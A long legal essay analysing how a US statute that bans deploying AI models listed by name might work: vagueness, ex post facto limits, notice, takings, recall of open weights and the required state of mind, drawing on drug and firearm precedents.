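The Fifth Amendment's vagueness doctrine bars the government from punishing people under a criminal law that is too unclear. The law must give ordinary people fair warning of what it forbids, and it must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

Courts usually judge vagueness on the facts of the case, as the trial court explained in *United States v. Klecker* (2002). A defendant whose conduct the law clearly covers cannot win by showing that the law would be unclear for someone else. The deployer of Model A's compressed copy would therefore probably lose a vagueness challenge, even if no one could tell whether the law covered the fine-tuned version.

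Courts are stricter with laws that affect speech, and a defendant could argue that publishing weights is speech. Some courts have treated source code as protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, which people can't read, but no settled rule excludes it.

A defendant with a borderline model would have a strong case. The sellers of AET could at least look up both molecules in a chemistry book. A developer could not lawfully deploy Model A to compare a new model with it, and might not have access to the tests if the agency had kept them secret for safety. Scores also vary with the wording of the questions, the tools the model has and the people who take part. If only a dozen beginners tried each model, the difference between four steps and six could be chance. Two competent laboratories might reach opposite conclusions, and a prosecutor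 could choose the one that supported a conviction, which is very close to what troubled Babcock.

The government would reply that criminal law often depends on questions of degree. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for vagueness but said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. The phrase "substantially similar" has also survived in the Analogue Act for forty years. Babcock objected in part that the Act did not require defendants to know about the similarity, but *McFadden v. United States* (2015) has since weakened that objection by requiring proof of knowledge. AI companies can also find out what they have more easily than most drug sellers can. Many already test their models for dangerous abilities, and these tests produce a numerical score, which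 chemists lack when they compare two molecules.

The government's argument is probably good enough to save the statute as a whole. Individual prosecutions would still fail when the government's own testers disagreed, and there might be quite a few such cases if models that fall just short of a listed one are common. A conviction for deploying the fine-tuned version would be at risk, but one for deploying the compressed copy would be fairly safe.

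Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by replacing the phrase with a numerical threshold. For instance, an unlisted model could count as listed if beginners complete at least five steps with its help in a test that meets stated conditions. Developers would need a way to find out their model's score before deployment. If the test had to stay secret, a government laboratory could run it for them and give them a written result.

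### How long a named listing would matter

Chemists often design a new drug to get round a ban, but AI companies would build rivals to Model A even if nobody listed it, because they compete for customers. So listing a model by name keeps a dangerous ability scarce only until another developer catches up.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. If Model A led the field when it came out on 1 March, a three-month lag would mean that an open-weight model matched it around 1 June, the day of the listing. But the estimate concerns general ability, and dangerous abilities may spread at a different speed. Some developers remove virology from their training data, which could make their models lag further behind in that area. A specialist developer might also get ahead in it.

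Catching up with a leading model can be quite cheap. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed its o1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's final training stage at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of chips, so a newcomer would have to spend much more. DeepSeek also trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. One of them, small enough to run on a single powerful machine, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a mathematics competition.

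The restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a more recent example. Weaker models, including a Chinese one, could write the same exploit code, so restricting Fable 5 by name did little to keep foreign users from getting that ability. But this does not show that any rival had matched Mythos 5 at its best.

Listing a model by name would keep an ability scarce for perhaps three months to a year, possibly longer if the ability depended on data that few people have. An AI agency that worked at the DEA's usual speed might finish listing a model only after equally dangerous ones had become common, so only an emergency listing would be fast enough to make much difference.

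Even a few months can be valuable. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in widely used software, companies could use the time to fix those flaws. The benefit is smaller for a model that helps people make viruses, because developing and stockpiling vaccines usually takes longer.

The agency would also list later models faster, because most of the work in listing Model A goes into designing a reliable test and deciding what score is too high. It can then give the same test to the rival, perhaps within weeks if it has to recruit new beginners and within days if software can do the scoring. If it tested every strong model on release, a company that switched from Model A to the rival might have only a short period of lawful use, and no jury would have to decide how similar the two models were.

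## Listing a model that is already in use

By the time the agency lists Model A on 1 June, people have been using it lawfully for three months. The statute in the example bans deploying a listed model, which means running it or making it available to others. Nobody can go to prison for deploying Model A before 1 June, but many people will break the law that day just by continuing to deploy it.

### What changes on 1 June

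The developer has the simplest task, which is to switch off its service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and take the weights off its website. It committed no offence by training and releasing the model. It would probably not be responsible for what the 50,000 downloaders do next, unless it helped them, for instance by selling them technical support.

If a company has built Model A into a product through the developer's API, the product stops working when the developer switches off the service, and the company breaks no law. If the company runs its own copy of the weights, the product keeps working until the company shuts it down. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts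 a day. If an agency listed that model with immediate effect, Airbnb would have to turn off the assistant the same day or risk prosecution.

Contracts often don't cover the loss of a model already in use. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the 18-day loss of Fable 5 was too long for the credits usually given for brief outages, but too short to let customers end the contract. They advise customers to make suppliers show that they can switch to another model.

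If the statute bans only deployment, a person with a copy on a laptop can keep the file but can't run it. Other users may not realise that they have the model. Suppose a company sold a translation gadget in May with a compressed copy of Model A inside. The sale was lawful, but a tourist who turns the gadget on in July is running a listed model. Congress is unlikely to want to punish the tourist, so the statute would need to exempt such users or require proof that they knew what they were running.

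The site that hosts the file is making the model available, so it has to take the file down. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. The site could find unaltered copies by their fingerprints, but it would need to compare weights to find ones that have been both renamed and modified.

The table assumes that the person has whatever state of mind the statute requires.

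| Conduct | If the law bans deployment | If the law also bans possession |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading Model A in March | Lawful | Lawful |
| Serving it to customers on 31 May | Lawful | Lawful |
| Keeping an unused copy on 2 June | Lawful | Crime |
| Running a copy on 2 June | Crime | Crime |
| Sending a copy to a friend on 2 June | Crime | Crime |
| Leaving a file-sharing program on, so that strangers can still fetch the file | Crime | Crime |

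### Why this is not retroactive punishment

The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws. The Supreme Court said in *Calder v. Bull* (1798) that these include laws that criminalize an act that was innocent when it was done and laws that increase the punishment for a past crime. A listing on 1 June therefore can't make a criminal of someone who ran Model A in April and then stopped.

Possession is harder because it can begin before a ban and continue after it. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) faced the ex post facto objection when it banned bump stocks, which many people had bought lawfully. ATF answered in *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018) that the rule would punish only people who still had one after it took effect. It relied on *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), which concerned a man who had bought alcohol before his state made it illegal to possess. The Supreme Court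 found no ex post facto violation because the state was punishing him for keeping the alcohol after the ban.

ATF also cited the case of a man named Mitchell, who had bought a gun and been convicted of domestic violence before Congress barred people with such convictions from having guns. The Fourth Circuit held that the dates of the purchase and the conviction did not matter, because the crime was having the gun after the ban began.

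Under these cases, Congress could ban continued possession of Model A, and a ban on running it would be even easier to defend. More than 2,100 people told ATF that its bump-stock rule would punish law-abiding citizens, and many objected that owners would become felons overnight. ATF replied that owners could avoid this by getting rid of their bump stocks in time. That answer works only if owners have time to comply. If a possession ban took effect without warning, everyone with a copy of Model A would immediately be in breach. The ban would not be retroactive, but a court might well find it unfair to convict someone who deleted the file later that day.

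### When a listing becomes binding

Most of the 50,000 downloaders will not read the Federal Register on 1 June, but in law this usually doesn't matter. Under the U.S. Code's *Filing document as constructive notice* (2023), filing a rule with the Office of the Federal Register normally gives notice to everyone the rule affects, once the office has made a copy available to the public. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held an Idaho farmer to a published rule that excluded his wheat from insurance, even though a local official had told him the crop was covered. This principle has exceptions in criminal cases, such as *Lambert v. California* (1957).

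The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* usually requires an agency to wait at least 30 days after publishing a new rule before enforcing it. The agency can skip the wait if the rule relieves a restriction, if it is a statement of policy or interpretation, or if the agency has "good cause", which it must explain when it publishes the rule. An emergency listing of Model A would need the good-cause exception unless Congress had written a special exception for such listings.

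Courts look closely at good cause when a rule creates a crime. In April 1975 Alex Gavrilovic and five other men prepared to make mecloqualone, a sedative not yet on any drug schedule, in a St. Louis warehouse. On 25 June a DEA agent who was watching them warned headquarters that they would probably begin production within a week. The DEA published the listing on 8 July, made it effective two days later, and arrested the men on 31 July. All six were convicted, but the Eighth Circuit vacated their convictions in *United States of America v. Alex O. Gavrilovic* (1977).

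The judges said an agency has a "heavy burden" if it wants to shorten the wait before a rule makes lawful conduct a crime. The DEA had known for almost a year that mecloqualone acted much like a drug already on the schedules. It had listed a second drug in the same notice, with the same findings about its danger, and given that one the usual delay. It could also have asked a court to close the laboratory immediately, because the men had not registered as drug manufacturers. The judges concluded that the DEA's real reason for hurrying was to catch these six men. The listing therefore did not take effect until 30 days after publication, a week after the arrests.

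The government also argued that its proposal in May had given enough warning. The judges replied that a proposal gives people a chance to comment, while the 30 days give them time to prepare for the final rule. Another appeals court, in a ruling available on Justia, also held that publishing a proposal does not start the 30 days.

An AI agency that had been testing Model A since March might face similar questions about why the emergency began on 1 June. It would have a much better case if it had discovered the danger in the last week of May. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the statute that an emergency listing takes effect on publication, as the sample standard does. The statute would have to say this explicitly, because courts do not assume that a later statute overrides the Administrative Procedure Act.

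### Private letters and secret thresholds

Agencies must publish rules that apply to the public generally. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), the government can't hold a person to an unpublished requirement that it should have published, unless that person had actual and timely notice of the terms.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would probably pass this test, since Anthropic had a copy. Congress has also exempted export controls from the 30-day wait, but not from section 552. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it, according to the Harvard Law Review. Anyone else who read it there might have had actual notice of its terms, but the terms required only Anthropic to get a licence.

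Letters could not replace a public list of open-weight models, because the agency would not know the names of the thousands of people who had downloaded Model A. It could write to the sites that host the model and, if the statute allowed it, bind them within hours. An agency might sensibly send letters to the main hosts on the first day and publish the listing for everyone else.

A classified threshold, like the one in Executive Order 14409, would be much worse in a criminal law. If Congress banned every model that scored above a secret mark, a developer could commit the offence without being able to look up the rule. The constitutional right to due process would very probably prevent a conviction, even if the government invoked section 552's exception for properly classified material, because people can't follow a rule that the government won't let them read.

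The agency could still use a secret test to decide which models to list, as long as it published their names. Developers would find it hard to predict which models would be listed next, but anyone could check whether a model was already listed.

### What the government has told existing owners

When the DEA temporarily lists a drug, people who already have it must usually get a Schedule I registration, surrender their supply, or transfer it to someone who is registered. The duty generally begins on the day the order takes effect, at least 30 days after the DEA announces its plan. This suits laboratories and chemical companies, which know what they have in stock, but it would work less well for hobbyists with an old copy of Model A.

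Congress was more generous to gun owners in 1986, when it banned civilians from acquiring new machine guns but let them keep and sell those they already lawfully owned. The number of these guns could not grow, and ATF notes that their prices rose steadily. The same exemption for an AI model would soon become meaningless, because anyone with a lawful copy could make a thousand more, and the new copies would be identical to the old one.

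Bump stocks got no such exemption. Between 2008 and 2017, ATF had told makers of several designs that their devices were not machine guns. People could therefore buy them without a background check, and the devices had no serial numbers. ATF reversed its position after the Las Vegas shooting. The new rule, published on 26 December 2018, gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or leave them at an ATF office. ATF valued the lost property at $102.5 million.

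Nobody knew who had the devices. Some commenters on the rule pointed out that enforcement would depend on owners complying voluntarily, and that Massachusetts had collected few bump stocks after its own ban. An AI agency would have the same problem with Model A, and it couldn't easily check whether someone who claimed to have deleted the file had kept a backup.

In June 2024, more than five years after the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that ATF had exceeded its authority. By then, owners who had obeyed the rule had destroyed their property. A deleted model would be easier to restore if the agency or a licensed laboratory had kept a copy.

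### Could users claim compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Department of Justice told bump-stock owners that they would not be compensated, and its lawyers argued that the government owes nothing when it bans a dangerous object to protect the public. They cited *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that could spread a disease to apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the value of the trees.

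Owners relied on a more recent case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over, because the right to compensation covers ordinary belongings as well as land.

In 2021 the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by two bump-stock owners in *McCutchen v. United States* (on FindLaw) without choosing between these arguments. Congress had banned machine guns in 1986, before anyone made these devices, and the owners accepted that ATF's interpretation of the ban was valid. The court therefore concluded that they had never had a right to keep the devices, so the government had not taken such a right away. The court did not decide whether an order to destroy property can be a taking.

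*Cargill* removed the basis for that reasoning, since the 1986 law had never covered bump stocks. In September 2024 two gun dealers revived a similar lawsuit, and in May 2025 the court let their takings claim proceed (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2026). The government had argued that it never seized anything and only required owners to destroy their devices. The court answered that a legal duty backed by criminal penalties can be enough for a taking.

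Similar claims over Model A would depend on what the law required. If it banned deployment but let people keep the file, the claims would probably fail. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court held that the government could ban the sale of lawfully acquired eagle feathers without compensating their owners, partly because the owners could keep the feathers. A duty to delete Model A would give owners a stronger case. Most would have little to gain from suing, since they downloaded the file for free, but a company that had spent millions of dollars adapting it might try.

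It would also matter whether Congress passed the statute before or after 1 March. If the statute came first, the government could use the argument from *McCutchen* and say that everyone who downloaded Model A knew the agency might list it. A company could reply that the machine-gun law described the forbidden object in detail, while a listing statute leaves the choice of models to an agency. That reply seems reasonable, but the company's chances would be much better if a court later found the listing unlawful.

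Congress can compensate people even when the Constitution doesn't require it. For example, it funded a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American telephone networks. A smaller fund could help hospitals or local governments replace a listed model.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

Model A is harder to recall than a faulty car, because its developer can't contact most of the people who downloaded it, and a downloader may have several copies. Even if 99 percent of downloaders deleted their files, at least 500 copies would remain, and anyone who kept one could put the model back online.

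In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Derived models make a recall even harder. Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited by longform.social. If a listing of Qwen also covered models derived from it, it would affect all of them at once, including many whose users had never heard of Qwen.

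In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned about this problem in a report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the spread of these models to the spread of Huawei's equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. They noted that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They wrote that tracing the results is far harder than finding a radio on a tower, and that replacing them "can take months of work".

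According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the warning was that replacing the AI models themselves would take several years and cost billions of dollars. Both estimates could be right if one company needs months to replace a model and the whole economy needs years. The chairmen want to discourage companies from using Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulty. Some companies could probably switch much faster, particularly if they used the model for a simple task and already had another one ready.

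The chairmen also recommended an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would let a hospital or a bank check within a day whether it was using Model A, without having to ask each of its suppliers. It would not help anyone find a copy of the model on a private laptop.

A listing could still do some good after release. Large websites would remove Model A, and companies worried about legal risk or their reputations would stop using it. People who wanted a copy would have to look harder for one, and some would give up. But the people most likely to keep it would include those who wanted it for the dangerous capability that led the agency to list it.

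### Rules for the transition

Congress could soften the change with a **grace period**, during which existing users could keep running the model. Ninety days, as with bump stocks, would give many companies time to test a replacement, but it would also give a would-be attacker ninety more days to use the model. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the grace period to companies that already had Model A in a working product and that registered within a week.

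A **deletion duty** would go further by making it a crime to keep the file. Its main advantage is that prosecutors could prove the offence easily. Running a model on a private computer can leave little evidence, but investigators who find the weights can identify the model. But the duty would also cover thousands of people who had forgotten about the file or had a copy in an old backup. To avoid this, Congress could make it a crime to keep the model only after an official had personally told the holder to delete it.

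**Licences for existing users** would suit researchers and companies with secure computers, and would resemble the registration system for drugs. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register a gun that he already possessed illegally, because registering it would have incriminated him. An AI agency should therefore let people apply before their possession or use becomes a crime, and protect them from prosecution while it considers their applications.

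Congress could also **punish only new distribution**. The federal government's December 2025 restriction on foreign-made drones targeted new models and components, so farmers and police departments could keep flying the drones they already had. This option would cause the least disruption, and it would stop Model A from spreading further through lawful channels. But all 50,000 downloaders could keep using the model, so the option is weak if even one of them might use it to build a virus.

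The best arrangement for Model A would probably combine several of these. The ban on new distribution would start immediately, because taking a file off a website requires little preparation. Companies with existing products could apply for a 90-day licence if they blocked questions about viruses and kept the weights secure. Everyone else would have to stop running the model at once, but keeping an unused copy on a disk would not be a crime. For a model that could carry out cyberattacks by itself, even a licensed grace period might be too dangerous.

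### Listing before release

If the agency had listed Model A on 28 February, the day before its release, there would have been no downloaders to notify and no products to replace. The developer would have lost its expected sales, but it would still have had the only copy and could have tried to make the model safer.

To list a model before its release, the agency would have to see it before the public did. Companies can already give the US government early access voluntarily under Executive Order 14409. A statute could require developers of the most capable models to submit them for testing 30 days before releasing the weights. That would be a form of licensing for those 30 days, because a developer could not lawfully release the model during that time. Afterwards, the developer could release it unless the agency had listed it.

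Early testing would miss some dangers. Officials had reportedly approved Fable 5 for release before they learned of the jailbreak. A developer could limit the damage by offering a model only through its own servers for the first few months. If users discovered something dangerous in that time, the developer could still switch the model off.

An American agency would also have little power over a release in another country. The House chairmen wrote that in September 2026 an American developer evaluated a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The developer found the model about as good at building complete cyberattack tools as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Even if the agency had listed Zhipu's model on the day it was released, anyone could already have downloaded it.

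## What the accused must have known

People can run a listed model without knowing that it is on the list, or even which model it is. Whether they have committed a crime depends on the mens rea, or state of mind, that Congress requires. Congress could make it a crime to deploy a listed model regardless of what the person knew, or punish only people who knew about the ban and deliberately broke it.

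Suppose prosecutors charge three defendants with deploying Model A on 1 July, a month after the listing:

- The developer received a letter about the listing on 1 June but kept serving the model to its customers.
- A start-up answers customers' emails with a model called Harbour. A stranger made Harbour by fine-tuning Model A and published it under the new name. The start-up never learned where it came from.
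- A hobbyist downloaded Model A in March and uses it at home to translate recipes. The hobbyist knows that it is Model A but never saw the notice in the Federal Register.

### Five possible requirements

The table starts with the requirement that is easiest for prosecutors to meet and ends with the hardest.

| What prosecutors must prove about the accused | Developer | Start-up | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
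| Nothing (strict liability) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that the model was Model A or came from it | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Also knew of the dangerous ability that led to the listing | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Knew that the model was on the list | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knew that deploying it was illegal and did so anyway (wilfulness) | Guilty, unless it sincerely thought the ban did not apply | Not guilty | Not guilty |

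The hobbyist is easier to convict than the start-up if prosecutors need to prove only that the accused knew which model they were deploying. The hobbyist knows that, and ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. But someone who uses Model A only to translate recipes may not know that it can help people make viruses.

The start-up would lose its defence if it had deliberately avoided learning the truth. Just Security notes that prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through this kind of "willful blindness". If an engineer noticed that Harbour's outputs kept identifying it as Model A, and the founder told her not to look into it, a jury could treat the founder as having known.

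### Convictions without proof of knowledge

The leading case for strict liability is *United States v. Balint* (1922). A 1914 federal law made it a crime to sell opium or coca products without a written order from the buyer on an official form. Prosecutors charged Balint and others with selling without the forms but did not allege that the sellers knew what the drugs were, so the trial court dismissed the charge. The Supreme Court, where nobody appeared for the defendants, reversed the dismissal.

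The law did not mention knowledge, so Chief Justice William Howard Taft had to infer what Congress intended. He concluded that it meant sellers to find out "at [their] peril" whether the law covered their goods, because it considered the danger to buyers worse than occasionally punishing an innocent seller. He thought Congress had probably also considered that sellers could find out and that knowledge was hard to prove.

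Those points apply well to Model A's developer, which can easily check what is on its own servers, but less well to the start-up. The start-up could compare Harbour's weights with a reference sample of Model A if the agency provided one, but few small companies would think to do so.

In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), the statute did mention knowledge, making it a crime to "knowingly" violate a shipping regulation. A company had shipped sulfuric acid and another acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as the regulation required. It argued that prosecutors had to prove it knew the regulation existed. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that prosecutors had to prove only that the company knew the facts. A shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would be innocent, but one who knew it was acid would be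 guilty even if they had never heard of the labelling rule.

The majority reasoned that acid is so likely to be regulated that anyone who handles it must be presumed to know about the rules. It suggested that the Constitution might require more for ordinary things such as pencils and dental floss. It also contrasted the case with tax law, where "willfully" protects people who honestly misunderstand what they owe. Model A's developer could use a similar defence under a wilfulness requirement if its lawyers had sincerely advised that the listing did not cover its service.

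Justice Potter Stewart's dissent applies closely to the hobbyist. He thought the decision would make little difference to trucking companies and regular shippers, because juries would readily infer that they knew the rules of their business. It would mainly affect the "casual shipper", who might send one such package in a lifetime and could now go to prison for a year.

### Limits on strict liability

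The Court was more protective of the defendant in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents found an AR-15 rifle in Staples's home. Someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, so the rifle could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jury it was enough if he knew he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated.

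The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court normally presumes that Congress wants some guilty state of mind. It distinguished guns from drugs and hand grenades because about half of American homes had a gun, and a person could own one "in perfect innocence". The long prison sentence also counted against strict liability, because early strict-liability offences usually carried fines or short jail terms. In an 1867 Massachusetts case, for example, the maximum was $200 or six months.

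AI models are closer to guns than to grenades in this respect, because most people use them for ordinary work. If Congress banned the deployment of listed models, set a long prison term and did not mention knowledge, courts would probably follow *Staples*. Where a list entry covers models made from Model A, prosecutors would then have to prove that the start-up knew Harbour was made from Model A. But *Staples* applies only when a statute doesn't address knowledge, and the Court said Congress could explicitly remove the requirement.

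The Constitution also limits the punishment of people who did not know of a legal duty, but the limit is narrow. *Lambert v. California* (1957) concerned a Los Angeles law that required people with felony convictions to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived there for over seven years without registering. A court fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years, without letting her present evidence that she had not known about the duty. The Supreme Court held that her conviction violated due process because her conduct was "wholly passive", nothing about living in Los Angeles would have prompted her to ask about registration, and she had no chance to comply once she learned of the duty.

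Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would be "an isolated deviation". *Lambert Revisited*, an article from the University of Virginia's law school, argues against reading the case as creating a general constitutional right to some warning that one's conduct may be illegal, because such a right would extend the Constitution too far into ordinary criminal law.

The hobbyist therefore could probably not rely on *Lambert*, since running a model is an act. The case would be more useful to a defendant if Congress made it a crime to keep the file. Someone who downloaded Model A in March and forgot about it has done nothing since the listing, much as Lambert did nothing after her conviction except keep living in the city.

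### The seller who checked the list

Stephen McFadden tried to sell only drugs that were not on the government's list of controlled substances. In 2011 he sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, from Staten Island to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia. According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. McFadden* (2016), he had checked the list on the DEA's website, which at the time did not warn that the law also covered unlisted analogues.

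On 21 October 2011 the government added two of his three products, MDPV and methylone, to Schedule I. He destroyed his stock of both as soon as he found out, and later refused to sell them to an undercover agent. He went on shipping the third, 4-MEC, until his arrest in February 2012. Prosecutors treated all three as analogues and charged him for selling them, including his sales of MDPV and methylone before they were listed. The jury convicted him on nine counts, and the judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

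The trial judge had not told the jury that McFadden needed to know anything about the drugs' legal status or chemistry. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. According to the opinion on FindLaw, prosecutors can prove knowledge in an analogue case in two ways:

1. The accused knew that the substance was "controlled", meaning that it was on the federal schedules or that the Analogue Act treated it as if it were. The accused need not have known which substance it was.
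2. The accused knew the features that made the substance an analogue, which are its chemical structure and its effects. The accused need not have known that the law covered it.

The government had proposed an easier test, under which the accused needed to know only that the substance was illegal or regulated under any law. The Court rejected this because many substances that are not controlled drugs are also regulated.

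The case then went back to the Fourth Circuit, which had to decide whether the mistake could have changed the verdict. Police had begun recording McFadden's calls with the shop's owner on 25 August 2011. In the calls he described the drugs' active ingredients and compared their effects to those of cocaine and methamphetamine. The court upheld his conviction for conspiracy and the five for shipments after that date, but overturned the three for earlier shipments. South Carolina Law Review's *U.S. v. McFadden* explains that on those three counts a jury could have found that he knew federal law controlled the drugs, but the evidence was not overwhelming.

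Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed with part of the Supreme Court's reasoning. The majority had said that a person who knows he is selling heroin is guilty even if he does not know that heroin is on the schedules. Roberts thought the seller should also have to know that the drug is controlled. The difference hardly matters for heroin, but he pointed out that few people could say that the cough suppressant hydrocodone is a controlled substance and that another, dextromethorphan, is not. He compared the offence to receiving stolen goods, where a person must know that the goods are stolen but need not know that receiving them is a crime.

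His argument is stronger for AI than for drugs, because model names are obscure and change often. But courts would more likely follow the majority's view. If Congress copied the drug statute and made it a crime to "knowingly" deploy a listed model, the hobbyist would probably be guilty if they knew the model was Model A, even if they didn't know it was listed.

### Proving knowledge of a look-alike model

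Suppose Congress also passed an AI version of the Analogue Act, covering any model that descends from a listed one and scores similarly on the test for dangerous abilities. A company in McFadden's position might check the list, delete Model A and switch to Harbour the same day.

Prosecutors could win a conviction by showing that the company knew the law treated Harbour as listed. A letter from the agency or a memo from the company's lawyers might prove that. It would also be enough if the supplier had told the company that Harbour was "one of the banned ones", even if the company did not know which one.

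Prosecutors could instead prove that the company knew the facts that brought Harbour under the law, namely that Harbour came from Model A and roughly how much it helped beginners make a virus. A company that had fine-tuned Model A itself and then tested the result would know both. It could not defend itself by saying that it had never heard of the analogue rule.

A company that never tests its models may not know what they can do. Just Security points out that AI models can have abilities that surprise even their creators, so prosecutors could not assume the developer knew about them. A knowledge requirement therefore gives companies a reason not to test. Wilful blindness would cover a company that cancelled a test because it feared the result, but probably not one that had never considered testing. Congress could solve this with a separate duty to test the most capable models, enforced by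 civil fines.

A knowledge requirement can also protect licensed users. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a case about doctors who prescribed controlled drugs, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applies to the drug statute's exception for authorised conduct. Under similar wording, a researcher who honestly misread a licence to study Model A would have a defence.

### Executive Order 14294

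In Executive Order 14294, signed on 9 May 2025, President Trump complained that federal regulations filled more than 175,000 pages and that nobody knew how many crimes they contained. The order covers any federal regulation enforceable by a criminal penalty. It would probably cover a rule listing Model A, although the government could argue that the statute creates the crime and the rule only identifies a model.

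The order describes strict-liability offences as "generally disfavored" and asks agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Under the order, new rules with criminal consequences should state the mental state (mens rea) required for each element of the offence. If a rule creates a strict-liability crime, the agency must send it for White House review, which could seriously delay an emergency listing.

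Under the order, agencies deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should consider the harm or risk, the defendant's potential gain, any specialised knowledge the defendant had, and whether the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. All four factors would favour referring Model A's developer. The hobbyist gained almost nothing and did not know about the rule, so an agency following the order would probably not refer that case.

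The order does not bind Congress, which can still pass a strict-liability statute, and it does not change how courts interpret one. It creates no rights that a defendant can enforce, so the hobbyist could not have a charge dismissed because prosecutors had ignored the order. It does not apply to laws or regulations related to national security, and a list of dangerous AI models might well fall under that exception. A later President could revoke it. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected that its practical effects might be limited.

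Agencies have begun to publish the lists of offences that the order requires. In April 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) listed 62 of its own, after asking its components to focus on those it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or intended to enforce. The order strongly discourages prosecuting offences missing from these lists, so an AI agency would need to list the offences it wanted enforced.

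### Who should face strict liability?

There is a reasonable case for holding large developers strictly liable if the penalty is a fine. They know that governments watch their models closely, and they have lawyers who can check the list daily. Knowledge is also hard to prove in a large company. One team may know that an old product still runs Model A while another knows about the listing, and prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone knew both. A fine that did not depend on knowledge would encourage the company to keep track of its models.

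A small fine would not deter a company that earned billions from a listed model, so Congress would still need a prison term for executives who deployed one knowingly. Congress could also make the fine civil, which would avoid convicting anyone without proof of a guilty mind and would fit the executive order better. A civil fine seems preferable unless Congress particularly wants the stigma of a conviction.

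The case is much weaker for everyone else. Start-ups often cannot tell where a model came from, and hobbyists do not read the Federal Register. Even a small fine would leave a person with a criminal record. Careful people might avoid even harmless open-weight models because they could not be sure what they were running.

Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence to prove knowledge, even if the accused claims not to have seen the list. They already do this in drug cases, where the Supreme Court has mentioned concealment and evasive behaviour as evidence. Someone who renamed the Model A file on 2 June and moved it to a hidden folder would have trouble claiming ignorance.

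The agency could also ask the sites that host models to message everyone who had downloaded Model A using an account. The messages should name the model and say plainly that running it is now a crime. The 2014 case against FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies shows why warnings should be clear. Officials had allegedly warned the company several times about such pharmacies. But according to Just Security, the judge asked to hear from two DEA agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any of these pharmacies. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

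Congress could write the two rules like this:

> A person who deploys a listed model, knowing that it is on the list or was made from a model on the list, may be imprisoned for up to five years. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must pay a civil fine if it deploys a listed model, whatever it knew.

The developer would be liable under both paragraphs if it had trained Model A with that much computation. The start-up and the hobbyist would be innocent until someone told them about the listing, and would then have to stop using the model.

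## How a listing can be contested

A defendant may know that a model is on the list and still think it does not belong there. The agency may have relied on a bad test, or an official may have wanted to hurt the developer. The developer could object to the agency before the listing or to a court afterwards, and anyone facing prosecution might want to challenge the listing at trial. Congress can restrict each of these opportunities, but not completely.

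### Before the listing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Usually the government must tell people what it plans to do and let them respond before it acts. The leading case on how much process it owes them is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors, without a hearing in person. The Supreme Court found this sufficient, partly because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money wrongly withheld. It weighed three things:

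1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

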